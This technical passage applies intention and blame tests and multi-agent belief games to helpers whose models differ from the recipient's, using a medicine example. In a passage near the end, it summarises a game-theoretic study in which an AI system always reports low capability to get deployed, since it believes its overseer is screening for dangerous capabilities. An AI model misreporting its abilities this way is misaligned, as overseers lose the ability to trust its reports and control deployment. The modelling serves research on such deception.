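One pair of animations in the first experiment shows why both parts matter. Blue tries to help in both and seems to work equally hard, but Red needs the help in only one. Participants held Blue more responsible for Red's success in that one. Across the first experiment, intention had a weight of 0.69 and the difference made had a weight of 0.25. The combined model fitted best for 30 of the 50 people who judged responsibility. In the second experiment, the weights were 0.38 for intention and 0.55 for the difference made, and the combined model fitted best for only 14 of 50. One part alone better described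 the other participants. The combined model therefore describes the average judgement well, but many individuals seem to rely mainly on intention or mainly on the difference made.

The second experiment includes a Blue that only appears to help. It has a negative $\chi$, but it also gets a reward for making Red believe it wants to help. In one animation, it walks up to a box, picks it up as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it was. Red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue hinders Red by misleading it, without putting anything new in its path. Participants generally recognised that Blue meant to hinder, and one remarked on how craftily it had lured Red into expecting help.

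These results bear on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule that an agent deserves no praise for a good outcome she didn't intend. If the outcome would not have happened without her, a weighted sum gives her some responsibility even if she intended the opposite. The weights from the first experiment would give her a score of about 28 out of 100. But responsibility for a success is not the same as praise, and the score is an extrapolation, because none of the 54 animations in the first two experiments shows Blue trying to hinder Red when Red would have failed without Blue. How people judge such accidental help remains to be tested.

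In the third experiment, 100 people judged both agents after Red had failed. Half of them had first seen an earlier round between the same pair, in which Blue either helped Red succeed or hindered it in exactly the same way. Those who had seen the earlier round held Red more responsible for the failure (72.7 on average, against 44.0) and Blue less responsible (49.9 against 59.5). Wu and colleagues predicted Red's responsibility by asking whether Red would have succeeded if it had learned from the first round what Blue was like. Their predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.79. People thus partly blame a recipient for turning down help that the recipient had good reason to expect.

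## Deciding whose model counts when helper and recipient disagree

Ana and Ben both want Ben to recover, so they can agree that recovery is the benefit variable but disagree about the medicine. Ana thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of curing him and no chance of hurting him, while Ben thinks it has no chance of curing him and a 40 per cent chance of keeping him ill. Whoever judges whether Ana intends Ben's benefit has to choose one set of probabilities for the test, and the result depends on that choice.

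### Four kinds of disagreement

In the medicine case, Ana and Ben disagree about probabilities. They list the same four types of patient and agree on what the dose would do to each, but they disagree about which type Ben is likely to be.

People can also disagree about causal structure. Suppose Ben has a fever, and Ana cools him with wet towels because she thinks the fever is slowing his recovery. Ben thinks the infection causes both the fever and the slow recovery, and that neither affects the other. They may agree that high fevers and slow recoveries went together in every past patient, and still disagree about whether the towels will speed his recovery.

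Sometimes the two models don't have the same variables. Ben may believe that health is a balance of four humours and want his balance restored, while Ana's model includes bacteria but no humours. Mistaken identity is another example, because someone may have two variables for one man.

Finally, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what counts as a benefit. A hospice patient and his nurse may agree on how much a sedative will reduce his pain and how many hours of conversation he will lose, but disagree about whether to call it a benefit because she cares more about the pain and he cares more about the conversation.

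An epistemic state $(\Pr, \mathcal{K}, \mathbf{u})$ can represent three of these disagreements. Ana and Ben can have different probabilities in $\Pr$ and different views of benefit in $\mathbf{u}$. Since $\mathcal{K}$ can contain several causal models, Ana can also be certain of one in which fever slows recovery and Ben of one in which it doesn't. They can't use different variables, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume for ease of exposition that all the models in $\mathcal{K}$ share the same variables. Someone has to match the variables first, which is harder than choosing between two sets of probabilities or utilities.

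### What happens with the wrong numbers

Suppose we judge Ana with her own utilities but Ben's probabilities. Giving the medicine is then worth 1 and waiting is worth 6. Giving fails the first requirement, that no alternative be better, so she didn't intend to give it. She also didn't intend to affect anything by giving it, because waiting is at least as good as giving even with nothing fixed. The empty set therefore meets condition (a), and no larger set can be minimal. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result for the same reason. This result is absurd, because Ana measured out a dose and carried it upstairs.

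A hostile helper, Cora, shares Ben's beliefs about the medicine and values his recovery at −10. The effort lowers her utility by 1, as it does Ana's. Giving the medicine is worth −2 − 1 = −3 to her and waiting is worth −6, so she gives it. If we fix his recovery at what it would be after a dose, waiting is worth −2 and she would wait instead, so she intends to affect his recovery. Of the two results she thinks possible, she prefers the one where he stays ill. She therefore gives Ben the medicine in order to prevent his recovery, though to an observer this looks the same as Ana giving it.

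A third helper, Dev, also shares Ben's beliefs and, like Ana, values Ben's recovery at 10. He also values the approval of Ben's mother at 6, and he gets it only by giving the medicine. Giving is worth 2 + 6 − 1 = 7 to him and waiting is worth 6, so he gives it. With the approval fixed, waiting is worth 12, so he would wait. With the recovery fixed, waiting is worth only 2, so he would still give the medicine. Dev therefore intends to get the approval but doesn't intend Ben's recovery.

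The table shows the results of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for these helpers, and for the carer who leaves the medicine in the cupboard, with the right model and with a wrong one. The utilities are the helper's own unless noted otherwise. For the carer, the model needs the separate effort variable introduced earlier.

| Helper and act | Model used | Giving | Waiting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
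| Ana gives | her own | 8 | 3 | intends his recovery |
| Ana gives | Ben's probabilities | 1 | 6 | no intention (false denial) |
| Carer waits | her own | 1 | 6 | intends his recovery |
| Carer waits | Ana's probabilities | 8 | 3 | no intention (false denial) |
| Cora gives | her own | −3 | −6 | intends to prevent his recovery |
| Cora gives | Ana's probabilities | −10 | −3 | no intention (misses the malice) |
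| Cora gives | Ana's probabilities and utilities | 8 | 3 | intends his recovery (false certificate) |
| Dev gives | his own | 7 | 6 | intends only the approval |
| Dev gives | Ana's probabilities | 14 | 3 | intends the approval and the recovery (false certificate) |

A careful judge can catch the false denials, because in each one the helper chose the option that has the lower value for her under the judge's model. People don't do that on purpose, so unless the act was an accident, the judge must have attributed to the helper beliefs or wishes that she doesn't have.

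The false certificates come with no such warning, because the act makes sense given the wrong probabilities. A judge who assumes that Cora shares Ana's beliefs about the medicine, and who sees her go to some trouble to give it, will conclude that she wants Ben well. That judge is wrong about both her beliefs and her wishes, and each error makes the other harder to notice. A single act isn't enough to tell Cora from Ana. With Dev, the judge can reach a false certificate by getting only the probabilities wrong. Dev does care about Ben, but on this occasion that concern counted against giving the medicine.

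### Intention and blame need different beliefs

Under these definitions, an intended outcome is a reason for acting, and a helper can act only on her own beliefs. Ben's belief that the medicine is harmful played no part in Ana's decision to get it from the cupboard. If we replace her probabilities with his, we are asking about an imaginary person with her wishes and his beliefs, who would not have gone to get it.

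Blame is different. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who drinks several bottles of beer, drives, and runs over a pedestrian. He may honestly have thought an accident unlikely. They also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition, having been too lazy to read the literature that warned about it. In both cases they would judge the man by probabilities other than his own, and for the doctor they specify the ones he should have had. Their degree of blameworthiness for a bad outcome, comparing the act $a$ with an alternative $a'$, is

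$$\delta\cdot\frac{N-\max\big(0,\;c(a')-c(a)\big)}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which $a$ makes the outcome more likely than $a'$ does (zero if it makes it less likely), $c$ is the cost of an action and $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. The fraction reduces the blame when the better action would have been expensive.

Suppose a leaflet in the medicine box supports Ben's figures, and Ana never unfolded it. She would have lost nothing by waiting, so the fraction is 1. On her own probabilities, the dose lowers the chance that Ben stays ill from 0.7 to 0.1, so $\delta$ is zero and so is her blame. On the leaflet's probabilities, the dose raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.8, so her blame is 0.4. She still meant to cure him. If we also used the leaflet's figures to test her intention, we would have to say that she didn't give the medicine intentionally, and we would misclassify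 a careless act as an accident.

The beliefs someone ought to have had aren't always the right ones for blame either. Suppose the leaflet supports Ana's figures and Cora is the one who hasn't read it. Her dose will probably do Ben good. She was trying to keep him ill, but her blame for any continued illness is zero on the probabilities she should have had. It is 0.4 on her own probabilities. The definition allows the judge to use whichever probabilities seem appropriate. It seems sensible to judge malice by her own beliefs and carelessness by the beliefs she should have had. A judge worried about both could calculate both numbers and take the larger.

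### Louis, his uncle, and help given unknowingly

The example of Louis, who accidentally runs over his uncle on the way to murder him, comes from a 1966 essay by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Ward and colleagues represent the case with two models, one of Louis's beliefs, in which his uncle and the pedestrian he hits are different people, and one of the facts, in which they are the same person.

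Much depends on which model we use, as we can see with some invented numbers. Suppose his uncle's death is worth 100 to Louis, running anybody over is worth −50 because of the trouble it brings, and he gives probability $p$ to the pedestrian being his uncle. Ignoring the value of his original plan, hitting the pedestrian is worth $100p - 50$ and avoiding him is worth 0, so Louis would hit him on purpose only if $p$ were at least one half. With $p$ at one in a thousand, hitting him is worth −49.9, so Louis would not have wanted to hit this man even if he had been in full control of the car.

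In the factual model, $p$ is 1 and hitting the pedestrian is worth 50, but avoiding the pedestrian would be worth 100 if the uncle's death were guaranteed. A judge using this model would therefore find that Louis killed his uncle intentionally, even though he only lost control of a car.

The same thing can happen when the intention is kind. Marta is on her way to the bank to send money to her brother, whom she hasn't seen for years. She is so preoccupied with the plan that she leaves her purse on the bus, and the man who finds it and spends the cash is her brother. She wanted to help him and did, but not intentionally, so she earns no praise under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule that unintended good outcomes earn none. Like Louis, she may be delighted when she finds out, but being pleased with a result afterwards doesn't show that she intended it.

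In a variant of the story, Marta keeps her purse and gives £20 to a man begging at the bus stop, not recognising him as her brother. Her model treats the man and her brother as two people. She intends the man to be better off and has no intention about her brother, so the praise she is due is positive for the first outcome and zero for the second. Someone who knows the facts would use a single variable for both outcomes and wouldn't know which amount of praise to attach to it. Most people would say that she was kind to her brother without knowing it, which seems right. That judgment uses her model to establish that she was kind and the facts to identify whom she helped.

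### Wanting what Ben wants and doing what Ben wants

Ana wants what Ben wants, which is for him to recover. She isn't doing what he wants, which is to leave the medicine alone. Somebody who sets out to help Ben could have either of these in mind, and they correspond to different utilities:

$$10\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{Ana}}(R_{G\leftarrow g}=1)-g \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{Ben}}(R_{G\leftarrow g}=1)-g.$$

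With the utility on the left, giving is worth 8 and waiting is worth 3, as before. With the utility on the right, Ana puts a weight of 10 on Ben's own expectation of recovery. Giving is then worth 1 and waiting is worth 6, so she waits.

The case for using Ana's expectation is that Ben wants to actually get well, rather than just expect to. If a man reaches for a glass of cleaning fluid, thinking it is water, someone who knocks it out of his hand goes against his choice but acts in line with what he wants. Ana is in the same position if she really does know more about the medicine than Ben does.

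Serving someone's expectations can also go badly wrong. In *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI could learn what a person values, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He ranks a world low when he notices mass graves in its news broadcasts, but he misses killings that were never reported. The AI concludes that he prefers unreported genocides to reported ones. Ana could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If she is trying to raise Ben's expectation of recovery, she can do so by talking to him. If she persuades him that a dose gives him a 90 per cent chance, giving it is worth 8 by his expectation, whether or not she told him the truth. So if Ben's expectation is to count, it should be the one he had before she tried to change it.

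The objection to using Ana's expectation is that doing so is paternalistic. It is Ben's body, and he has said no. People who override someone else's wishes for that person's good are usually confident in their estimates, and some of them are wrong. The man with the glass would thank his rescuer as soon as he smelled what was in it, but Ben may believe for the rest of his life that Ana's medicine made him worse.

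In a reply to Wentworth's essay, Abram Demski argues that a helper does best from the recipient's own perspective by using the recipient's beliefs as well as his values. Demski imagines an AI that has learned a person's values perfectly but believes the moon is made of blue cheese. The person would have every reason to distrust its plans. If he does trust the AI's judgement, an AI that started from his beliefs would trust that judgement too, so he loses nothing by having his beliefs used.

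Suppose Ben gives probability $q$ to Ana's figures being right and $1-q$ to his own. Including the cost of her effort, he expects giving to be worth $1 + 7q$ and waiting to be worth $6 - 3q$, so giving is better when $q$ is above one half. So if Ben trusts Ana's figures more than his own, she can use his beliefs throughout and still give him the medicine. Their disagreement matters only if it remains after each has taken the other's opinion into account. Ben may know something about his allergies that should change Ana's figures, and if she changes them for that reason, she is learning from him rather than deferring to him.

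A common reply to the charge of paternalism is that a helper should follow Ben's informed preference, meaning what he would want if he knew the relevant facts, which may differ from what he says now. Demski reaches a similar position, holding that people's actual beliefs are often too muddled to build on, so a helper should use the beliefs they would endorse on reflection. If Ben would accept Ana's figures after reading the leaflet, then the informed Ben would want to be given the medicine.

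This works best when Ben is awake and there is time for Ana to hand him the leaflet and ask, but that is also when she needs it least. If he is unconscious, she has to guess what he would have said, and it is very easy to assume that he would have agreed with her. It also doesn't help when the disagreement is about values. A leaflet might settle which type of patient Ben is, or whether fever slows recovery, but the hospice patient already knows everything the nurse knows. If the nurse says that he would choose the sedative if he were better informed, she is treating a difference in values as a mistake about the facts.

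If the model contains a variable $C$ for whether Ana does as Ben asks, the test of intention can show which reading of "help" she has in mind, though not which reading is right. Let her utility be $10R + kC - G$. Giving the medicine against his wishes is worth 8 and waiting is worth $3 + k$, so she overrules him whenever doing as he asks is worth less than 5 to her. With $k = 4$ she gives the dose, and she intends his recovery, because waiting would be worth 13 if he were as likely to recover without the dose. She cares about his wishes but doesn't intend to respect them. It is accurate to say she intended Ben's benefit if "benefit" means his recovery, but Ben could fairly object if anyone took it to mean more.

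### When the two models have different variables

We could replace Ana's probabilities with Ben's because both were about the same variable, $R$. We can't do this when Ben wants his humours balanced, because Ana's model has no variable for their balance.

Wentworth argues that this is the normal situation. People infer most of what they care about rather than observing it, including whether other people are happy, and they infer even that there is a tree in front of them. Inferred variables are called latent variables. People's values depend on the latent variables in their own models, and some of these, such as the happiness of ghosts, may not correspond to anything. If a helper uses the recipient's model, her predictions may therefore be as bad as his, but if she uses her own, the things he values may not be defined in it.

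Wentworth poses the problem for an idealised recipient who has a single causal model, a utility function over its variables and a sharp boundary between himself and the world, and who chooses whatever maximises his expected utility. Real people are messier, but the problem arises even for this recipient, so human irrationality can't be its only cause. Wentworth doesn't solve the problem, but he sees some hope because some latent variables track real patterns. Someone with a completely different picture of the world could still notice that examining one tree tells you about other trees.

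#### A coarse model and a detailed one

The easiest case is where one model is a summary of the other. Suppose Ben thinks only in terms of being well or unwell, $W$, while Ana keeps track of whether the infection has cleared, $I$, and whether the fever has gone, $F$. Ben counts as well when both have happened. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, work out when a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. They start from a function $\tau$ that turns each detailed state into a coarse one, as "infection cleared, fever still there" becomes "unwell". The central requirement is that it mustn't matter whether we intervene first and summarise afterwards or the other way round:

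$$\tau\big(M_L(t,\,\mathbf{Y}\leftarrow\mathbf{y})\big)=M_H\big(\tau_{\mathcal U}(t),\;\omega(\mathbf{Y}\leftarrow\mathbf{y})\big).$$

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model $M_L$ in setting $t$ and then summarise the result. On the right, $\tau_{\mathcal U}$ coarsens the setting, $\omega$ coarsens the intervention, and we work out the result in the coarse model $M_H$.

This definition is too easy to satisfy if we may choose $\omega$ freely. We can adapt an example from Beckers and Halpern to the sickroom. In one model, Ben recovers exactly when he gets the dose, and in the other, his recovery has nothing to do with the dose. Suppose the only intervention we allow in the first model is setting the dose, and the only one we allow in the second is setting both the dose and the recovery to the same value. Each model then counts as a transformation of the other, although they disagree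 about whether the medicine works, which is the one thing that matters to Ana. An older, weaker definition also lets us choose the probabilities, and it can relate two models that have nothing in common.

The remedy is to derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if $\tau$ maps the detailed states that the first allows to exactly the coarse states that the second allows. Every coarse state must also correspond to some detailed state under $\tau$, so that the coarse model can't contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks. Under these conditions, the two models of the dose no longer pass.

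In Ana's model, setting the infection and the fever together corresponds to setting $W$ in Ben's. Clearing the infection alone leaves both "well" and "unwell" possible, so by the rule it corresponds to doing nothing in Ben's model, yet in Ana's it may well change whether he gets better. We therefore have to leave it off the list of allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern find the same thing with a moving object. Its mass, speed and height determine its kinetic and potential energy, but setting the mass alone doesn't correspond to any particular change in the energies.

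The test of intention still works under that restriction. To test whether Ana intends Ben to be well, in his sense, we fix the infection and the fever together at the values they would have after a dose, which the restriction allows. The summary would be a problem if it left out something that mattered. If a patient whose fever has gone but whose infection remains is likely to relapse, and one with only a lingering fever is not, then "unwell" groups states with different consequences, and Ben's model can't predict relapse correctly.

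This assumes that we already have both models and the function between them, and that one model is a true summary of the other. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the idea to models that match only approximately. Neither version would reconcile Ana and Ben over the wet towels, because removing the fever can speed up his recovery in her model but not in his, so neither model is a summary of the other.

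#### Looking for the match

Often nobody supplies the function between the two models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a method for finding one automatically. The paper considers a single agent that replaces its ontology, the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. For example, an agent may be built to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that has no atoms in it, its goal becomes undefined. The same method would apply to a helper who has the new model and a recipient who has the old one.

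Both models have a finite number of hidden states. Each action $x$ has a matrix $T^x$ of probabilities for moving between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc looks for a function $\phi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, together with a second function in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be a true inverse. They should make each model as good a simulation of the other as possible, which means minimising

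$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big).$$

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each observation term, which can't be right because the matrix dimensions wouldn't match. The version here follows the paper's description in words.) The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that $\phi$ maps it to.

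In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks its corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position about evenly between the old second and third. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

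The same matrix gives a less clear answer for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the new fourth position would be worth 1 to it and the middle position about 0.5. These values may be the best available translation, but it isn't obvious that they reflect what the agent wanted. Goals that the agent can check by looking carry over well to the new model, but Ben's humours are more like the middle of the corridor, where the translation is less certain.

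De Blanc assumes that both models have finitely many states and use the same actions and observations, and acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and impractical for large models. A further difficulty for judging helpers is that the program looks for the least bad match and cannot report that no real match exists, so if one model contained ghosts, it would still match them with something in the other.

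#### When a match is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one person's latent variable is certain to have a counterpart in another person's model, whatever that model is like. They assume that the two people make the same predictions about at least two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They also assume that each person's latent variables mediate between these observables, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latents.

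Say that Ben talks about having "the chill" and Ana talks about a bacterium. $X_1$ is how he looks and feels in the morning and $X_2$ is the same in the evening. If all that connects his mornings with his evenings is whether he has the chill, then the chill satisfies mediation. The guarantee requires one more condition, redundancy, which is that the morning alone is enough to tell whether he has the chill, and so is the evening alone:

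$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if Ben's variable is a natural latent, then it is a function of whatever Ana uses to explain the connection between the mornings and the evenings. Intuitively, the mornings and the evenings each carry the information about the chill, and only Ana's own latent connects them in her model, so her latent must contain that information too, even if she has no word for the chill.

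They also prove the converse, that if Ben's variable doesn't satisfy redundancy, Ana could have a model in which it has no counterpart. She could use the morning symptoms themselves as her latent variable, because once we know them, nothing further links them with the evening symptoms. Ben's variable is then a function of hers only if the morning symptoms determine it. She could equally use the evening symptoms, and then those would have to determine Ben's variable too.

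In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a coin of unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first batch, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Anyone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

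Ana and Ben disagree about the medicine, so they don't make all the same predictions. But the theorem requires them to agree only about the two observables. They can agree about what being ill looks like from morning to evening, and so be talking about the same recovery, while disagreeing completely about what would cause it. We assumed this when we used a single variable $R$ for both of them.

The agreement has to be close, though. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that a very small change in the probabilities can undo the result when the latents are only approximately natural. A later addition to that post reports that one way of constructing the latent, by redrawing each observable given the others, still works in the example where the result fails. Many pairs of observables also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some feature can be determined from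 either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that feature.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also covers only prediction, not intervention. In the wet towel example, Ana and Ben could predict the same fevers and recoveries and mean the same thing by "fever", yet disagree about what happens when someone removes the fever. The test of intention requires fixing variables from outside, so a match that holds for prediction isn't enough. We would still need to check, as Beckers and Halpern do, that intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

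If the humours fail all of these tests, Ana can't intend to balance them, because her model has no such variable. She can look for something similar that Ben would accept instead. Demski points out that people have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and suggests that a helper should handle such cases in the way the person would endorse. Ana might also burn the herbs Ben asks for in order to reassure him. She can intend to reassure him without believing in humours, but only if her model has a variable for what he believes.

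## Modelling what each believes about the other

In every version so far, Ana either gave Ben the medicine or didn't, and his beliefs about it mattered only to whoever was judging her. If Ben is awake and can refuse, his beliefs matter to Ana too, because offering the medicine does no good unless he accepts it. Her choice then depends on what she thinks he believes.

Suppose she has three options. She can offer the medicine openly, which lowers her utility by 1 as before. She can stir it into his drink without telling him, which lowers her utility by 3. Or she can do nothing. Ben can take or refuse an open offer, and for now he never suspects that the drink contains medicine.

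Hammond and colleagues assume that everyone in a causal game knows its probabilities, so we have to choose whether to use Ana's or Ben's. If we use Ana's, Ben expects to recover with probability 0.9 if he takes the medicine and 0.3 if he doesn't, so he accepts and Ana offers. If we use Ben's, he would refuse an offer. Ana also believes his figures in this game, so doing nothing is worth 6 to her, offering is worth 5, and hiding the dose is worth −1. She therefore does nothing. Neither game represents the actual situation, in which Ana believes in the medicine and Ben doesn't.

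If we keep Ana's probabilities and give Ben a utility of 0.2 for swallowing the medicine and 0.6 for not swallowing it, he refuses, as he should, but for the wrong reason. The model describes a man who dislikes medicine rather than one who thinks it will keep him ill, so no leaflet would change his mind. The players also know each other's utilities, so Ana would always expect him to refuse. The game therefore cannot represent the surprise people often feel when someone turns down their help.

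### A game for each point of view

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop the assumption that everyone knows the one true game. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, looks like a causal game, except that its arrows need not stand for causes. Their incomplete-information version is a tuple

$$\mathcal{S}=(N,\,S^*,\,\mathbf{S}),\qquad\text{where each } S\in\mathbf{S}\text{ has the form } S=\big(\mathcal{M}^S,\,(P_i^S)_{i\in N}\big).$$

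$N$ is the set of agents and $\mathbf{S}$ is a set of subjective games. Each subjective game $S$ in $\mathbf{S}$ has an ordinary diagram $\mathcal{M}^S$ and, for every agent $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ that gives the agent's beliefs about which game in $\mathbf{S}$ is the real one. $S^*$ is the game the modeller takes to be correct.

Let $\mathcal{M}^A$ be the medicine diagram with Ana's probabilities and $\mathcal{M}^B$ the same diagram with Ben's. If each knows what the other thinks, two subjective games are enough:

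$$S^A=(\mathcal{M}^A;\ \text{Ana certain of }S^A,\ \text{Ben certain of }S^B),$$
$$S^B=(\mathcal{M}^B;\ \text{Ana certain of }S^A,\ \text{Ben certain of }S^B).$$

Ana is certain of $S^A$, in which Ben is certain of $S^B$, in which Ana is certain of $S^A$, and so on without end. If Ana instead wrongly assumes that Ben agrees with her, her game becomes

$$S^{A\prime}=(\mathcal{M}^A;\ \text{both certain of }S^{A\prime}).$$

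The real Ben still holds his own view, but he doesn't appear anywhere in her picture of the world.

The beliefs have to satisfy a coherence condition,

$$P_i^S\big(\{S'\in\mathbf{S}:P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\big)=1,$$

which means that agents know their own beliefs. Ana may be wrong about the medicine and wrong about Ben, but she can't give any probability to a game in which she herself believes something else.

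The modeller still has to choose a diagram for $S^*$, and a pharmacologist might choose one that differs from both Ana's and Ben's. That choice affects how likely Ben is to recover, but not what Ana or Ben decides, because both act on their own beliefs.

### Why they may have no common prior

Economists usually handle private beliefs with a method that John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Nature draws a "type" for each player from a distribution that everybody knows, and each player sees only her own type. Players' beliefs then differ only because they have observed different things. Ana and Ben's beliefs might differ in this way if she has read a clinical trial and he once reacted badly to a similar drug.

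For subjective games, the method requires a single distribution $p$ that satisfies

$$p(S')=\sum_{S\in\mathbf{S}}P_i^S(S')\,p(S)\qquad\text{for every game }S'\text{ and every agent }i.$$

Ana is certain of $S^A$ in both $S^A$ and $S^B$, so her equation gives $p(S^A)=1$. Ben is certain of $S^B$ in both, so his equation gives $p(S^B)=1$. No distribution satisfies both equations, so two people can't have a common prior if each is completely confident in their own view and knows exactly how the other disagrees.

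If Ana thinks that Ben agrees with her, the equation does have a solution, but that solution puts all the probability on $S^{A\prime}$, so the common prior would give zero probability to the situation they are actually in. Foxabbott and colleagues reject the common prior assumption in their main example for this reason. They also cite a textbook result that systems of beliefs with a common prior have measure zero among all possible systems, so one picked at random would almost never have a common prior.

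People's beliefs aren't picked at random, so this doesn't show that common priors are rare in practice. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) grants that assuming a common prior is reasonable for people who have always received the same information, but objects that it requires an earlier stage at which everyone had identical beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs. That stage is hard to imagine for a helper and a recipient who grew up with different ideas about medicine.

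### Expecting others to act irrationally

Once we allow these beliefs, we need a way to predict what agents will do. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent expects to do better by changing only her own policy. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if the games and actions are finite and no agent forgets what she has seen or done. They argue that it is the wrong concept for agents with inconsistent beliefs, because it doesn't require an agent to think that the others are acting sensibly.

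In their example, a person is deciding whether to deploy an AI system. She can see how capable it is, and she wants to deploy it only if it reports its capability truthfully. The system wrongly believes she is testing for dangerous capabilities, sees only its report, and will deploy it if it seems weak. Suppose the system always reports low capability. The person's policy could then be to deploy it only when the report is true, and to act at random in the game the system imagines. She assigns that game zero probability, so nothing she does in it can lower her expected utility, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But the system thinks she believes they are playing that game, so it has no reason to expect her to act at random.

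The medicine example gives a stranger result. Under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, a policy contains one rule for each combination of what an agent observes and which actions are available. Ben observes the same offer and has the same two choices in Ana's game as in his own, so the same rule applies in both. By his own figures, he refuses any offer that Ana actually makes. In equilibrium, Ana therefore has to plan for a refusal even when she is sure that Ben shares her view of the medicine. In every Nash equilibrium of this model, she hides the dose from him although, as far as she knows, he would gladly take it.

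Foxabbott and colleagues also prove results for game trees, where a strategy can depend on a player's beliefs. In these trees, the Ben whom Ana imagines has his own strategy, but a Nash equilibrium doesn't require that strategy to be a good one. Ana may therefore expect him to accept or to refuse, without a reason for either.

### Working up from the bottom

They instead stop the chain of beliefs after a finite number of steps. In a depth-0 game for one agent, every other agent's policy is already fixed, so the agent faces an ordinary decision problem. In a depth-1 game, the agents have beliefs about depth-0 games, and in general, agents in a depth-$k$ game have beliefs about games of depth $k-1$ or less.

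We solve the model by starting at the bottom. For each agent with beliefs about depth-0 games, and each observation $o$ that the agent might make, we choose an action

$$\pi_i^*(o)\in\arg\max_{d}\sum_{S'}P_i^S(S')\sum_{U}\mathbb{E}_{S'}[U\mid o,d],$$

where $S'$ runs over the games in which the agent could observe $o$, and $U$ over the agent's utility variables in $S'$. If an agent has several decisions, we start with the last ones and work backwards. The resulting policy then replaces the agent's beliefs, which makes the model one level shallower. After $k$ rounds, every agent in the modeller's game has a policy, and Foxabbott and colleagues call the result a recursive best-response solution. Each agent does what is best given her beliefs, and expects the same of any agent to whom she attributes beliefs.

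They solve the deployment example in three rounds. The system assumes that the person expects a truthful report and will therefore deploy it if it reports low capability, so it always reports low capability. The real person foresees this and also sees the true capability, so she deploys the system only when the report is true. The system's capability is low with probability 0.9, so it gets the deployment it wants nine times out of ten, although it is wrong about her criterion for deploying it.

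Two rounds are enough for Ana and Ben. The bottom level requires an assumption about what Ben expects Ana to do, so we assume he expects an open offer.

In the first round, we work out what Ana expects Ben to do. If she thinks he shares her figures, she expects him to compare a 0.9 chance of recovery with the medicine to a 0.3 chance without it, and to take it. If she knows his real figures, she expects him to compare 0.2 to 0.6 and refuse. In the second round, we put that answer into Ana's decision problem. An offer he accepts is worth 9 − 1 = 8 to her, and one he refuses is worth 3 − 1 = 2. Hiding the dose is worth 9 − 3 = 6, and doing nothing is worth 3.

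| What Ana believes about Ben | Offering | Hiding | Doing nothing | Her choice | Doing nothing, with recovery fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He shares her figures | 8 | 6 | 3 | offers | 9 |
| Either is equally likely | 5 | 6 | 3 | hides | 9 |
| He has his own figures | 2 | 6 | 3 | hides | 9 |

If she gives probability $r$ to his sharing her figures, offering is worth $2+6r$, so she offers openly when $r$ is above two thirds.

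We also put the real Ben's best response into the modeller's game in the second round. In the top row, Ana makes her offer in good faith and Ben turns it down. She expected 8 but ends up with 2, by her own figures.

### Running the intention test on the result

The last column of the table comes from the test of intention. When Ana offers the dose openly, she expects 8. With nothing fixed, her best alternative is to hide the dose, which is worth 6, but if we fix Ben's recovery at what it would be under the offer, doing nothing is worth 9. When she hides the dose because she knows his figures, she expects 6. With nothing fixed, her best alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 3, but fixing his recovery again raises this to 9. She intends his recovery in both cases, because doing nothing would be better for her if his recovery were fixed.

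Her beliefs about Ben's beliefs change her method but not the benefit she aims at. The verdict doesn't depend on whether Ben consented. She would hide the dose as long as doing so lowered her utility by less than 6, and we could count a bad conscience as part of that loss. Whether hiding the dose also deceives him is a separate question.

We can run the test only because the recursion has settled what Ben does. His decision variable has become an ordinary variable with an equation, such as "refuse if she offers". This leaves an influence model in which Ana makes the only decision, the kind of model to which Ward and colleagues' definition of intention applies. Foxabbott and colleagues don't connect their solution with that definition, and none of their theorems guarantees that the combination behaves well, so it is best treated as a proposal.

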